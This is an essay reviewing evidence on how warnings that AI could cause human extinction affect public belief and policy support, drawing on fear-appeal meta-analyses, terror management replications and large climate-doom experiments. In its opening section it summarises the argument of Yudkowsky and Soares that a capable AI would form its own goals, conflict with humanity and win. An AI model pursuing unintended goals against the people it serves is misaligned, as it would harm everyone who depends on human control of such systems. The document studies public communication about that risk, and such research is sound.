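# How warnings that AI will cause extinction unless it is stopped affect the public and policymakers

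## What the narrative says and how its effects can be measured

Warnings that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction circulated among a small group of researchers for some twenty years before reaching a mass audience in the 2020s. They concern superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at practically every intellectual task, which the leading AI companies are trying to build. Many of the people who issue these warnings think it might cause human extinction (the extinction-risk message). Some go further and believe that anyone who builds it with methods like today's will kill everybody, so only a halt to development can save us (the extinction-by-default narrative).

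Those who hold the stronger view hope that stating it plainly will win support for a halt. Others, including some who share much of the fear, expect it to put listeners off or leave them hopeless. This is a factual question, but it is easy to get wrong, for instance by testing the weaker message and applying the results to the stronger one, or by measuring worry and inferring how people will vote.

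### The book's three claims

The best-known version of the narrative comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they wrote that if any company or group builds superintelligence using anything like current techniques and current understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die," and that they were not exaggerating for effect.

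They predict the death of the whole species, rather than mass unemployment or a dictatorship run with AI. They argue that a sufficiently capable AI will develop its own goals, that these will conflict with ours, and that we would lose the conflict. Scott Alexander describes the book's central analogy in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans ended up wanting many other things and inventing contraception. Training an AI to please its users could likewise produce a system that wants something nobody intended.

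They also claim that this is the default outcome if development continues. Alexander put MIRI's odds of extinction at about 95 to 99%, while remarking that its staff are cagey about the number. Soares (2026) has since used softer wording in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, calling everyone's death "the most likely outcome", which someone who put the odds at 60% could also say. He called "at least a 10% chance" a slightly weaker version of his view, though an audience may see a large difference between the two.

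The remaining claim is that only a halt can prevent extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "the default outcome is lethal, but the situation is not hopeless," because nobody has built superintelligence yet. The proposed remedy is an international treaty. A ban in one country would not be enough, according to *March to Stop Superintelligence*, the book's campaign page, because developers elsewhere would carry on. The draft agreement outlined in MIRI's *Summary* has fifteen articles. It would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations and require monitoring of runs above 10²². The book's own plan, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, would last for decades and include inspection of large collections of AI chips, a ban on research that makes training cheaper, and military strikes as a last resort against states that refuse to comply. Ordinary readers are asked to talk to people,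 protest, and vote.

The campaigners vary in how they describe what they want. The march page calls for a ban, which has no fixed end, while MIRI elsewhere asks supporters to press their representatives for an international pause, which is temporary. A survey respondent might well accept one but not the other.

### Weaker and mixed messages

The standard example of an extinction-risk message is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published on 30 May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..." The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the signatories, who included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the Center's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, the organisers kept the text short because people found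 it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and a succinct statement might make it easier.

The sentence contains no probability, date or remedy, so the chief executives of AI companies could sign it alongside Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to stop those companies' main project. Someone could agree with it while thinking extinction very unlikely and favouring nothing beyond more safety research.

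Other warnings include a probability. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, backed him. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate that the chance of AI killing all humans is "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". Hinton has said 10 to 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", an outcome that need not mean extinction.

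A 10% chance that AI will cause extinction sounds different to AI researchers than to the public. Among researchers, the figure can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. In ordinary life, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out, almost nobody would board an aircraft with those odds of crashing. A warning that AI might cause extinction is therefore not necessarily less frightening than a warning that it will unless it is stopped, even though it claims less.

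Some campaigns combine the weaker diagnosis with the stronger remedy. ControlAI, a British campaign group, cites experts on its front page, *Superintelligent AI*, who call AI an extinction risk on a par with nuclear war, and then asks for a prohibition on superintelligence. A bill in the United States Congress, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would likewise outlaw superintelligence, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has its rules in place.

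### Who spreads the message

For about a decade, wealthy donors who worried about AI mostly funded efforts to persuade elite institutions. Campaigns aimed at the general public are more recent. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* described them in April 2026. ControlAI pays established YouTube creators to cover the subject. The videos on its own channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science programme SciShow drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, has funded 30 projects through a digital media accelerator. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley recruited creators who had made videos about romance novels or climate change. The trailer for a documentary, *The AI Doc*, drew 5.8 million views.

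Politicians and company insiders now reach far more people than the book's authors could alone. Senator Bernie Sanders has appeared in a viral video on the threat, and Coxon's resignation post has had over 110 million views, according to Axios. The coalition is also broad. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice among those who want superintelligence prohibited.

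Little of this is purely the extinction-by-default narrative. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that videos backed by the campaign groups do not always discuss the direst forecasts, and some cover how fast AI is improving or odd behaviour in existing systems. Poll respondents who say AI frightens them may have heard any or none of these messages.

### Why certainty and a single remedy might matter

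Each camp believes its own message is also better publicity. Alexander, who counts himself among the moderates, reports in Astral Codex Ten that they expect caution to preserve their access to government, universities and industry. MIRI expects the public to be tired of hedged language and ready for someone who speaks without hedging.

In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares argues for bluntness. He says listeners take cues from the speaker, so a speaker who seems ashamed of a belief invites others to treat it as shameful. He also argues that a mild remedy can undercut a grave warning. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports, but which the governor vetoed. Soares thinks people notice the mismatch between believing everyone might die and asking for safety reports, and suspect the bill's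 backers of having another motive. His positive evidence is the praise the book received before publication, including strong endorsements from five of the seven national security professionals he approached. This evidence is weak because most of the elected officials and people working in AI whom he asked declined to comment, and an endorsement doesn't show that someone changed their mind. He concedes in a footnote that perceived arrogance and overconfidence can cause backlash.

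Research on health communication only partly supports being blunt. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) reviews experiments in which scientists or officials either hedged or did not. Hedging usually reduced trust in them only slightly, if at all. In one study, college students who read news articles about cancer research trusted the scientist more when the scientist admitted limitations. Open disagreement among experts did more harm than hedging. This is a problem for a claim as strong as the book's, because people who put the risk at 10% are in effect contradicting it. When vaccines turned out to be less effective than a government representative had said, trust fell further among people who had first heard the confident version. A campaigner who says that everyone will die might lose trust in a similar way if much more capable systems arrive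 and nobody dies.

None of these studies dealt with extinction, and most dealt with facts that are measurable in principle. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden, Freeman and colleagues (2020) acknowledge, as a limitation of their own experiments, that people may find uncertainty about the future harder to handle.

How much the remedy demands could affect people's response separately from how certain the warning sounds. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, proposed that people sometimes doubt a problem because they dislike its solution. Across three studies, they found that Republicans' scepticism about environmental science came partly from a clash between their values and the remedies most often discussed. A fourth study found the same tendency among supporters of gun control on the subject of crime,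 so it is not limited to conservatives. By this reasoning, a listener who distrusts treaties or wants their country to win the AI race has a motive to decide that superintelligence is harmless. Alexander describes a looser version of this habit, which he admits to sharing, in which people find it convenient to assume that a claim is false if it would change everything and is not obviously true.

But people who hear a single clear demand at least know what to ask for. It is hard to tell from the book's reception whether that outweighs the aversion, because its readers get the claim that extinction is nearly certain and the call for a treaty together. An experimenter would have to vary the two separately, telling some people that the risk of extinction is 10% and others that extinction is nearly certain, in each case with and without a call for a ban.

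### Three outcomes and a ladder of measures

A message of this kind can lead to mobilisation, in which people become more supportive of a policy or do more to advance it, such as voting, donating or contacting a representative. People can also reject the message, either through dismissal, in which they judge it false, exaggerated or unimportant and don't change their position, or through backlash, in which the message makes them less supportive of its aim or its messengers. It can also produce fatalism, the belief that the outcome is fixed whatever anyone does.

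These effects can all happen at once in different people, and an average will then hide them. If a warning pushes a tenth of the audience towards a ban and another tenth away from it by the same amount, mean support stays the same. Fatalism is also easy to miss because fatalists believe the warning completely and answer a question about the probability of extinction just as committed activists do.

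It therefore matters how far a study's measures extend from belief toward action. Belief is whether people think the claim is true, or how probable they think it is. Next comes concern, which is how much the claim worries them, and then salience, which is how high the issue ranks among the other things they care about. After these come policy support, which is what they want governments to do, and action, which is what they do themselves.

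Suppose, using invented figures, that a thousand people watch a short film based on the book. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction rises from 10% to 30%, and the number who call themselves very worried rises from 200 to 350. They still name prices, health care and immigration as the country's most important problems. Support for a treaty rises only from 650 to 660, since many viewers already supported one because they disliked AI's effect on jobs or electricity bills. Three people write to their representative. A campaigner could truthfully say the film had a large effect by citing the tripled estimate of the danger, while a sceptic could truthfully say it had almost none by citing viewers' priorities, their support for a treaty and the number who wrote.

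Real figures show similar gaps. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a July 2023 poll that reused the 2023 statement as a survey question, and 70% of American voters agreed with it. Yet the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its possible concerns about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The two results are compatible because people can agree that something should be a priority without ranking it above their other concerns. The most demanding measure of support is willingness to act. The book's campaign will hold its march in Washington only if 100,000 people pledge to come, and on 31 May 2026 the counter on *March to Stop Superintelligence* stood at 1,056. That is a low number for a cause with such wide nominal support, though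 nobody knows how many people had seen the page.

### What each kind of study can show

Randomised experiments give the best evidence of cause. Researchers assign people by chance to receive either the message or something else, so any later difference between the groups, beyond what luck would produce, comes from the message. These experiments are often unrealistic, because participants are paid to read a short text and answer questions minutes later. In a before-and-after test, researchers question the same people twice, with no comparison group. They can do this with a long talk or a whole film, but they cannot separate the effect of the message from the effect of being asked again, and participants are more likely to give the answer they think the researcher wants (a demand effect). The audience has also often chosen to attend, and may already think the risk is high. At a Harvard event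 about the book, Kestin and Soares found a median risk estimate of 50% before anyone had spoken.

Campaign groups often prefer to test messages against each other. In one common method, maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling message from a small set. This ranks the messages reliably, but the top-ranked message may still persuade nobody, because people can find an argument compelling when they already agreed with it. Polls of a representative sample show how common an opinion is at a given date and under a given wording, but rarely where it came from.

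The last kind of evidence is the case record, which covers what happened to a bill, a campaign or a politician after the warnings. It is the only evidence here with real stakes at the top of the ladder, and it is the hardest to interpret. After the veto of SB 1047, a friend of Soares who had helped draft the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial and might have passed in a weaker form, while Soares concluded that it had been too timid. Soares admits in *A case for courage* that the episode doesn't show which of them was right. Nobody can rerun the legislative session with a blunter bill to find out.

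## What research on fear appeals predicts

Psychologists have tested frightening messages since the 1950s, mostly to learn how to get people to brush their teeth, stop smoking or get vaccinated. Their classic experiments did not deal with AI, but they led to a detailed theory of when a warning makes people act and when it makes them avoid the subject. Researchers have since pooled the results of more than a hundred papers, which allows a rough check of that theory.

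### From tooth decay to a general theory

In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave American high-school students one of three illustrated lectures on dental hygiene. The mildest focused on cavities, while the harshest showed diseased mouths and warned of paralysis and blindness. A week later, students who heard the mildest lecture had improved their habits most, and those who heard the harshest had improved least. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Janis and Feshbach described several defensive reactions to an alarming topic. People may avoid thinking about it, turn on the speaker and reject the argument, forget the message, lose interest in it or play down the threat.

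The result suggested that fear persuades people up to a point and then backfires, but many later experiments found that more fear was more persuasive. In 1970 Howard Leventhal offered a way to reconcile these findings, proposing that frightened people respond to both the danger and the unpleasant feeling, and can relieve the feeling without doing anything about the danger.

In his 1975 protection motivation theory, Ronald Rogers proposed that people protect themselves to the extent that they think the harm would be severe, that it is likely to happen to them, and that the recommended response would prevent it. He multiplied the three factors, so a zero on any one of them leaves no motivation. By this reasoning, someone who is certain that AI will kill everyone and that nothing can stop it would have no motivation to act. In 1983 Rogers added self-efficacy, the belief that one can carry out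 the response.

Kim Witte thought these theories had come to neglect fear itself and could not explain why some frightening messages fail. In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992), she combined the work of Janis, Leventhal and Rogers into the extended parallel process model, which researchers still use.

### How Witte's model works

In the model, a listener first judges how bad the threat would be (severity) and whether it could happen to them (susceptibility). According to The Communication Initiative's summary of the model, a listener who sees little threat doesn't process the message, so the quality of the proposed remedy makes no difference.

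If the threat seems high, the listener becomes afraid and appraises efficacy, which means judging whether the recommended response works and whether they can carry it out. If they believe both, they turn to danger control, thinking about the threat and taking the recommended action. Otherwise they turn to fear control, which is an attempt to stop feeling afraid. They may deny the threat, avoid the subject or get angry with whoever raised it. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* gives the example of drivers who respond to a warning by deciding that they, at least, can text safely.

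Witte argued that people shift from acting on a threat to denying it when perceived threat begins to exceed perceived efficacy. A campaigner who makes the threat scarier without making the remedy more credible can therefore push listeners into denial. The effect depends on how listeners see the remedy rather than on its real merits, so an excellent treaty that nobody believes in does no more to prevent denial than having no treaty.

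The model fits dismissal and backlash well, since denial and anger at the messenger are both forms of fear control. Fatalism fits slightly less well, because a fatalist fully accepts the threat and rejects only the remedy. But in a 1987 experiment with warnings about breast cancer, Rippetoe and Rogers counted fatalism and hopelessness among the ways people cope with a threat without reducing it.

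### One warning with three remedies

Witte and her colleagues later developed a questionnaire that subtracts a person's threat score from their efficacy score. A positive result indicates danger control, and a negative result indicates fear control. Applying the same subtraction to the extinction-by-default narrative gives the model's prediction.

Suppose a listener hears that superintelligence will kill everyone. On a scale from 1 to 7, she rates the threat 7 for severity and 5 for the likelihood that it will happen to her, which average to a threat score of 6. The warning could come with no remedy, a personal remedy (giving up chatbots), or a collective one (an international halt to AI development). All scores in this example are invented.

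| Remedy offered | Would it work? | Can I do it? | Efficacy (average) | Efficacy minus threat | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 | −4 | Fear control |
| Give up chatbots | 1 | 7 | 4 | −2 | Fear control |
| International halt, if she doubts that people can win one | 6 | 2 | 4 | −2 | Fear control |
| International halt, if she thinks that people like her can win one | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | +0.5 | Danger control |

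Giving up chatbots is easy, but she can see that it would not stop anyone from building superintelligence. The halt would work, but she cannot bring it about. Both remedies get the same score, and in either case the model predicts that she will find some way to stop worrying. She will act only if she also believes that enough other people will join in. A listener who regards superintelligence as science fiction would rate his own susceptibility at 1, so he would never consider the remedy.

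The example also suggests that the stronger message, though more frightening, need not be more paralysing than the weaker one. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, the standard weaker message, offers no remedy, so it belongs in the first row of the table. The book by Yudkowsky and Soares offers a specific remedy and an assurance that it would work, but it rules out everything smaller. A reader who thinks a worldwide treaty is impossible therefore has nothing left to try, whereas someone who puts the risk at 10% can still hope that safety research or regulation will help.

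### What the pooled experiments show

Reviewers usually report results as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Witte and Allen (2000), in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, found that strong fear appeals persuaded people more than weak ones. Strong fear combined with a high-efficacy message produced the most behaviour change, and strong fear with a low-efficacy message produced the most defensive responses. Witte's model predicts this pattern, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks because, as Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) point out in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Witte and Allen tested the combination with an ordinary analysis of variance instead of the version designed for pooled studies. Bigsby and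 Albarracín's table of Witte and Allen's results also shows that fear appeals with a statement about whether the recommended response works had effects of d = 0.34 on intentions (24 studies) and d = 0.26 on behaviour (12 studies).

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) assembled a much larger collection in *Appealing to Fear*, with 127 articles, 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction, with a d of 0.29. This means a typical person who received the frightening message would score above about 61% of the comparison group. Messages with an efficacy statement had an effect of 0.43, and those without one still had an effect of 0.21. The team found no type of message, recommended behaviour or audience for which fear appeals reliably backfired.

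In *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour rather than thoughts or intentions. Six studies qualified. Threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and efficacy changed behaviour only when threat was high (d = 0.71). They advised against threatening messages unless a pilot study had shown that the campaign raised efficacy.

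### Whether fear works without a credible remedy

Part of this disagreement comes from what the reviewers counted. Tannenbaum's team averaged attitudes, intentions and behaviour together, and behaviour is the hardest of the three to change. It is much easier to frighten people than to get them to act. In the 71 samples that measured fear, the messages raised it by one standard deviation, more than three times their average effect on the outcomes. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) pooled 13 road safety experiments and found a large rise in fear but no significant change in driving. Many studies don't measure behaviour at all. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, and the only one that measured behaviour found that a frightening flipchart made no difference to how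 many people got a tetanus vaccine.

A more important difference is that the 0.21 is an estimate for audiences who mostly knew that a remedy existed, while few members of the public have any settled view on whether a treaty could stop AI. Tannenbaum's team compared messages that contained an efficacy statement with messages that didn't, and people who receive no such statement fall back on what they already believe. Most people already know that quitting smoking prevents lung cancer and that seat belts work, so a frightening message on those subjects can succeed without mentioning efficacy. Its success is weak evidence of how people respond when they think that nothing will work.

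Studies that varied efficacy within a single experiment give more direct evidence, and the data that Tannenbaum and colleagues published include several. In one by Smalec and Klingle, a frightening message urging people to get help for bulimia did far better than the comparison message when it described getting help as easy (d = 1.40), but worse when it described getting help as difficult (d = −0.60). Each of those figures comes from 22 people, so the exact sizes are imprecise. Wong and Cappella's experiment with anti-smoking messages had more than 270 people behind each estimate, and found that fear had no effect under low efficacy (−0.01) and a large one under high efficacy (0.81). In an experiment on tetanus, however, fear worked about equally well with and without an efficacy message.

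Fear appeals do sometimes backfire in individual experiments, and the claim that they never do applies only to averages. The results in Tannenbaum's collection also varied far more than chance would explain, so an average of 0.29 is compatible with some messages working very well and others doing harm. The case against a general backfire is still reasonably good, because the average stayed positive across nearly every category the team examined. Peters and colleagues found no effect of fear under low efficacy, but they had only six studies, so their result doesn't rule one out.

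The most direct evidence on hopeless messages comes from Bigsby and Albarracín, who distinguished between fear appeals that cast doubt on people's ability to protect themselves and those that didn't mention it. Across 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, fear appeals had an average effect of 0.31. The effect was 0.35 when the message said the recommended response works and 0.18 when it didn't address this. When the message cast doubt on the response, for example by saying that people can catch HIV even while using a condom, the effect was 0.23, which was not significantly different from the effect when the message didn't address this. When it called the response hard to carry out, the effect was 0.09, with a margin of error that included zero. Bigsby and Albarracín drew no conclusion from the last two results, which came from only 17 and 10 comparisons. There may be so few because researchers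 consider it unethical to frighten people and then tell them that nothing will help.

Bigsby and Albarracín recommended that a fear appeal always explain that the remedy works, but found no added benefit from also telling people that they can carry it out. This contradicts Witte's model, in which both matter, and an earlier review, *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, which put particular weight on self-efficacy. Bigsby and Albarracín were cautious about this finding because only one of the 84 papers they used had varied self-efficacy separately from response efficacy. Most health experiments also recommend something nearly anyone can do, so reassuring people that they can do it can help only a little.

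This research suggests that a warning about AI will probably persuade fewer people if it offers no remedy, but probably won't turn the average listener against the cause. Researchers have largely not measured how much harm a message does when it convinces people that there is no way out.

### Whether more fear helps

Tannenbaum and colleagues compared moderate and high levels of fear in 21 samples where researchers had used at least three levels. The most frightening messages did no better than the moderate ones (d = −0.05), though the margin of error, from −0.34 to 0.24, allows for a modest benefit or a modest harm. The results supported neither the older theory that strong fear backfires nor the theory that more fear is always better. A warning of a 10% chance of extinction may already be frightening enough that the extinction-by-default narrative, which presents death as certain unless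 AI is stopped, adds nothing through fear alone. Any advantage would then have to come from its clearer demand.

Messages that emphasised only the severity of the harm improved attitudes and intentions, but may have had no effect on behaviour. Messages that also emphasised the listener's own risk did change behaviour. Since nothing is more severe than extinction, campaigners have little to gain by describing it more vividly, but many listeners need convincing that it could happen within their own lifetimes.

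### Reminders of death

Terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s, gives a different reason to expect trouble from extinction messages. They argued that people know they will die and would be terrified if they dwelt on it, but control this terror by feeling that they are valuable members of a culture that will outlast them. A reminder of death should therefore make people defend that culture more strongly, favoring those who share their values and turning against those who don't.

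In the standard experiment, researchers ask some participants to write about their own death and others to write about something harmless, such as watching television. Everyone then judges someone who has praised or criticised their country. According to the theory, those who wrote about death should more strongly favour someone who praised the country.

If the theory is right, a warning of extinction might strengthen a nationalist's wish to beat China to superintelligence, or an engineer's faith in technology, and so increase resistance to a treaty. That would be a problem for anyone campaigning for a halt, and some message testers have used the theory to argue against extinction messages. But the prediction is not entirely clear, because human extinction would also destroy the culture that is supposed to provide the comfort. Someone who values their country's survival might defend it by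 supporting the halt.

For a long time the theory seemed well supported. Burke, Martens and Faucher pooled 277 experiments in 2010 and found a moderate effect. A literature of that kind can give a false impression if researchers publish their successes and leave their failures in a drawer, and larger, preregistered experiments have since done badly. (Researchers preregister an experiment by committing to its design and analysis before they see the results.)

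The best-known replication is *Many Labs 4*, which Klein and colleagues published in 2022. Seventeen laboratories repeated a 1994 experiment in which thinking about death had made Americans favour a pro-American essay writer over an anti-American one. Some followed a procedure that the original researchers had helped design, and others worked out their own. Among 1,550 participants, the effect did not appear in either set of laboratories. Sætrevik and Sjåstad also failed to find it in two preregistered experiments.

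Defenders of the theory, including Pyszczynski, objected that some laboratories had recruited fewer people than the original plan required. They reported that the effect returned when they excluded those laboratories and kept only the ones that had followed the authors' advice. Haaf and colleagues then reanalysed the data under many different rules about which participants to include. Most of these analyses favoured the conclusion that there was no effect, and the estimated effect size ranged from 0.03 to 0.18. The earlier experiments, many of which had a few dozen participants, were too small to reliably detect even an effect of 0.18.

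Tannenbaum's team tested the theory's predictions about fear appeals. In 89 of their 248 samples, the message explicitly mentioned death. The theory predicts that mentioning death should help when the recommended behaviour boosts self-esteem, hurt when it means giving up something that does, and work better after a delay. None of these differences was statistically reliable, though some estimates leaned in the predicted direction. For instance, messages that mentioned death and asked people to give up something that boosted their self-esteem had a slightly negative average effect (−0.11), but that estimate came from 18 samples and was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

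The evidence that reminders of death make people cling to their nation or ideology is now too weak to be a reason for dropping extinction messages. People may still dislike thinking about death, and some will avoid a book whose title says they will die, but Witte's model already accounts for that kind of avoidance.

### From personal acts to a collective one

About 80% of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis were about health. In nearly all such cases, the person who hears the warning can carry out the remedy and gets the benefit. Someone who stops smoking, for example, lowers their own risk of cancer regardless of what others do. But no individual can halt AI, and a halt would protect people who ignored the campaign as well as those who joined it.

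The results for subjects outside health give some reason for caution. Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of only 0.06 for messages about environmental or social concerns, against 0.55 for cancer. Tannenbaum's team found 0.24 for environmental and social messages, close to their overall average. These estimates come from only 11 and 13 studies, respectively, and many of those studies asked for personal actions too.

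One experiment in Tannenbaum's data comes closer to the case of AI. In 1965 Frederic Powell tested frightening messages about nuclear attack that argued for fallout shelters. When the message described a threat to listeners themselves, the more frightening version did worse than the milder one (d = −0.52). It did much better when the threat was to their families (0.84), and made no difference when the threat was to the nation (0.01). Each figure comes from fewer than 30 men, so the results are at most a hint that a campaigner might do better to talk about a listener's children than about humanity.

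Whether a remedy works is harder to judge when the remedy is political. A smoker only has to believe that quitting prevents disease, but a supporter of halting AI has to believe that a halt would prevent extinction, that public pressure could produce one, and that their own letter or vote would add to that pressure. To use invented figures, someone who gives the first belief a 90% chance of being true and the second 10% would put the chance that a campaign will save them at 9%, before considering whether their own letter matters. In their literature, campaigners argue hardest for the first belief, but many listeners probably find the second hardest to accept.

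Albert Bandura's concept of collective efficacy, a group's shared belief that its members can achieve something by acting together, fills part of this gap. It can be high even when each member feels powerless alone. Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears (2008) pooled 182 results on what leads people to take collective action such as protesting or signing petitions. The belief that the group could succeed, a sense of injustice and identification with the group each had a medium-sized effect. Efficacy and injustice had larger effects in disputes over a particular event or decision than in struggles against a lasting disadvantage such as discrimination. If the same is true of AI, it should be easier to mobilise people over a specific bill or a planned data centre than over the worldwide race to build superintelligence.

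In Witte's model, anger is a way of rejecting the message, because people direct it at the messenger. But in research on protest, anger at whoever is responsible for an injustice is one of the better predictors of action. A warning that describes extinction as the natural result of a technology gives listeners nobody to be angry with except the person warning them. Jacob Coxon instead blames AI companies, which he says are "gambling with our lives", and this could mobilise people who would otherwise have resented the warning. Whether a warning blames someone may matter as much as the probability of extinction it gives, and a test that varied only the probability would miss this effect.

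An experiment in Hong Kong suggests that telling supporters how many others are joining a protest can make some of them less likely to go. Cantoni, Yang, Yuchtman and Zhang (2019) asked university students how many of their peers they expected at an upcoming pro-democracy march, then told a random selection of them how many actually planned to go. Students who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to go, apparently because they felt that the march could do without them, while those who learned that it would be lower became more likely to go. The pledge threshold for the book's march on Washington similarly assures supporters that others will come, so it may carry the same risk.

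The Hong Kong movement already had a mass following, so its supporters could reasonably leave the marching to others. The book's march was far short of its target in May 2026, and supporters of a campaign in that position are more likely to doubt that the march will happen than to assume it can go ahead without them.

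## What experiments with climate doom messages found

Climate campaigners have argued for decades about whether to frighten people. Like AI campaigners, they ask for a remedy that no one can carry out alone. The political theorist Alison McQueen notes that fear appeals could make climate change more salient, while their critics call them undemocratic and counterproductive.

The climate messages tested in the experiments below were weaker than the extinction-by-default narrative and more like the extinction-risk message. They described catastrophe, sometimes for all of civilisation, but did not tell people that everyone would die unless governments adopted one particular remedy.

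### Early evidence that doom backfires

O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole (2009), in *Fear Won't Do It*, reported two studies of how people responded to pictures and icons of climate change. Frightening images caught people's attention and made the problem seem important, but also made them feel they could do little about it. Calmer images with a link to everyday life made people feel more involved. Because the studies relied on people's descriptions of their own reactions, they don't show what people did afterwards, or whether a frightening campaign would have recruited fewer people than a calm one.

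A better-known claim is that warnings of doom make some people stop believing in the problem. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer argued that many people need to see the world as just, orderly and stable. A forecast of disaster for people who have done nothing to deserve it threatens that belief, and people can protect the belief by denying the forecast.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes a study whose first experiment involved 97 Berkeley undergraduates. The students answered questions about how just they thought the world was, then read a news article about global warming that ended with either apocalyptic consequences or possible solutions, such as new technology to reduce emissions. Those who read about solutions were more open to believing in global warming. Among students who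 strongly believed in a just world, the apocalyptic ending increased scepticism and the hopeful ending reduced it. Students with a weak belief in a just world did not show this pattern.

In the second experiment, Feinberg and Willer tried to change the belief by having 45 people unscramble sentences saying either that justice will always prevail or that it often will not, according to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*. After seeing an alarming message, those whose sentences said justice will always prevail were more sceptical about climate change.

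These experiments had 142 participants between them, which is very few for a claim that one message affects two kinds of people differently. Willer and Feinberg themselves later said the original studies were too small to detect the effect reliably. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (2021), they and two colleagues proposed replications with 6,860 people and noted that public opinion had shifted since 2011. The original result is therefore a plausible hypothesis, but too weak a basis for expecting denial. Political ideology may matter more than belief in a just world. In *Correlates of climate change skepticism* (2024), Leka and Furnham measured both among 502 European adults and found that ideology was the most consistent predictor of scepticism.

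### The 63-country test

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues reported the largest experiment on climate doom in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024). They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to receive one of eleven messages, chosen from other researchers' proposals, or to read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

One of the eleven was deliberately full of doom and gloom. Participants read that climate change was happening faster than scientists had thought, and that if they mostly worried about polar bears and rising seas, "you are barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". The text warned of catastrophe within a young adult's lifetime but did not predict extinction. It included pictures, and participants rated their fear, helplessness and other emotions before and after reading it.

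The researchers then measured four things. Participants rated statements such as "Climate change is a global emergency" and said how far they supported nine policies, from carbon taxes to protecting forests. They also said whether they would share a climate fact on social media. Finally, they did a tedious task, searching pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid to plant a tree for each page a participant completed, up to eight.

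Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed most of the same data in *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, dividing each country's participants into a more liberal half and a more conservative half. The table combines both sets of results.

| Outcome | Effect of the doom message | Best result from any message |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0 to 100) | No significant rise in either political half | +2.3, from making climate change feel close to home |
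| Support for climate policies (0 to 100) | No significant rise among liberals, a fall among conservatives | +2.6, from writing a letter to a child who will read it as an adult |
| Willingness to share a climate fact | +12.1% | The doom message did best |
| Trees planted (0 to 8) | Fewer in both political halves | No message beat the passage from Dickens |

The doom message produced the largest gain in the experiment, in social media sharing, and some of its few losses. A campaigner who looked only at sharing would think the message very successful, but it did not detectably strengthen belief and it somewhat reduced support for policy.

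That loss of support was small. The message's effect on conservatives was about 1.7 points worse than its effect on liberals on a 100-point scale, with a margin of error from 0.2 to 3.3. Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues looked for such a difference with each of the eleven messages. Even if no message had really affected the two groups differently, there was a roughly 40% chance that at least one would appear to. Vlasceanu and colleagues also found a backfire when they sorted people by belief instead of ideology. Support fell among those whose initial belief in climate change was below about 65 out of 100. But this analysis used the same participants, and the researchers had to estimate their initial belief because they hadn't asked about it before showing the message. Few participants were in that range, since average belief was 86.

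### Why people shared more but planted fewer trees

One explanation is that sharing takes far less effort than planting trees. People also tend to pass on frightening news. In an article on the website Resilience, members of the research team offered the bleaker explanation that people who think we are doomed will post about it for a moment's pleasure but see no point in doing anything else.

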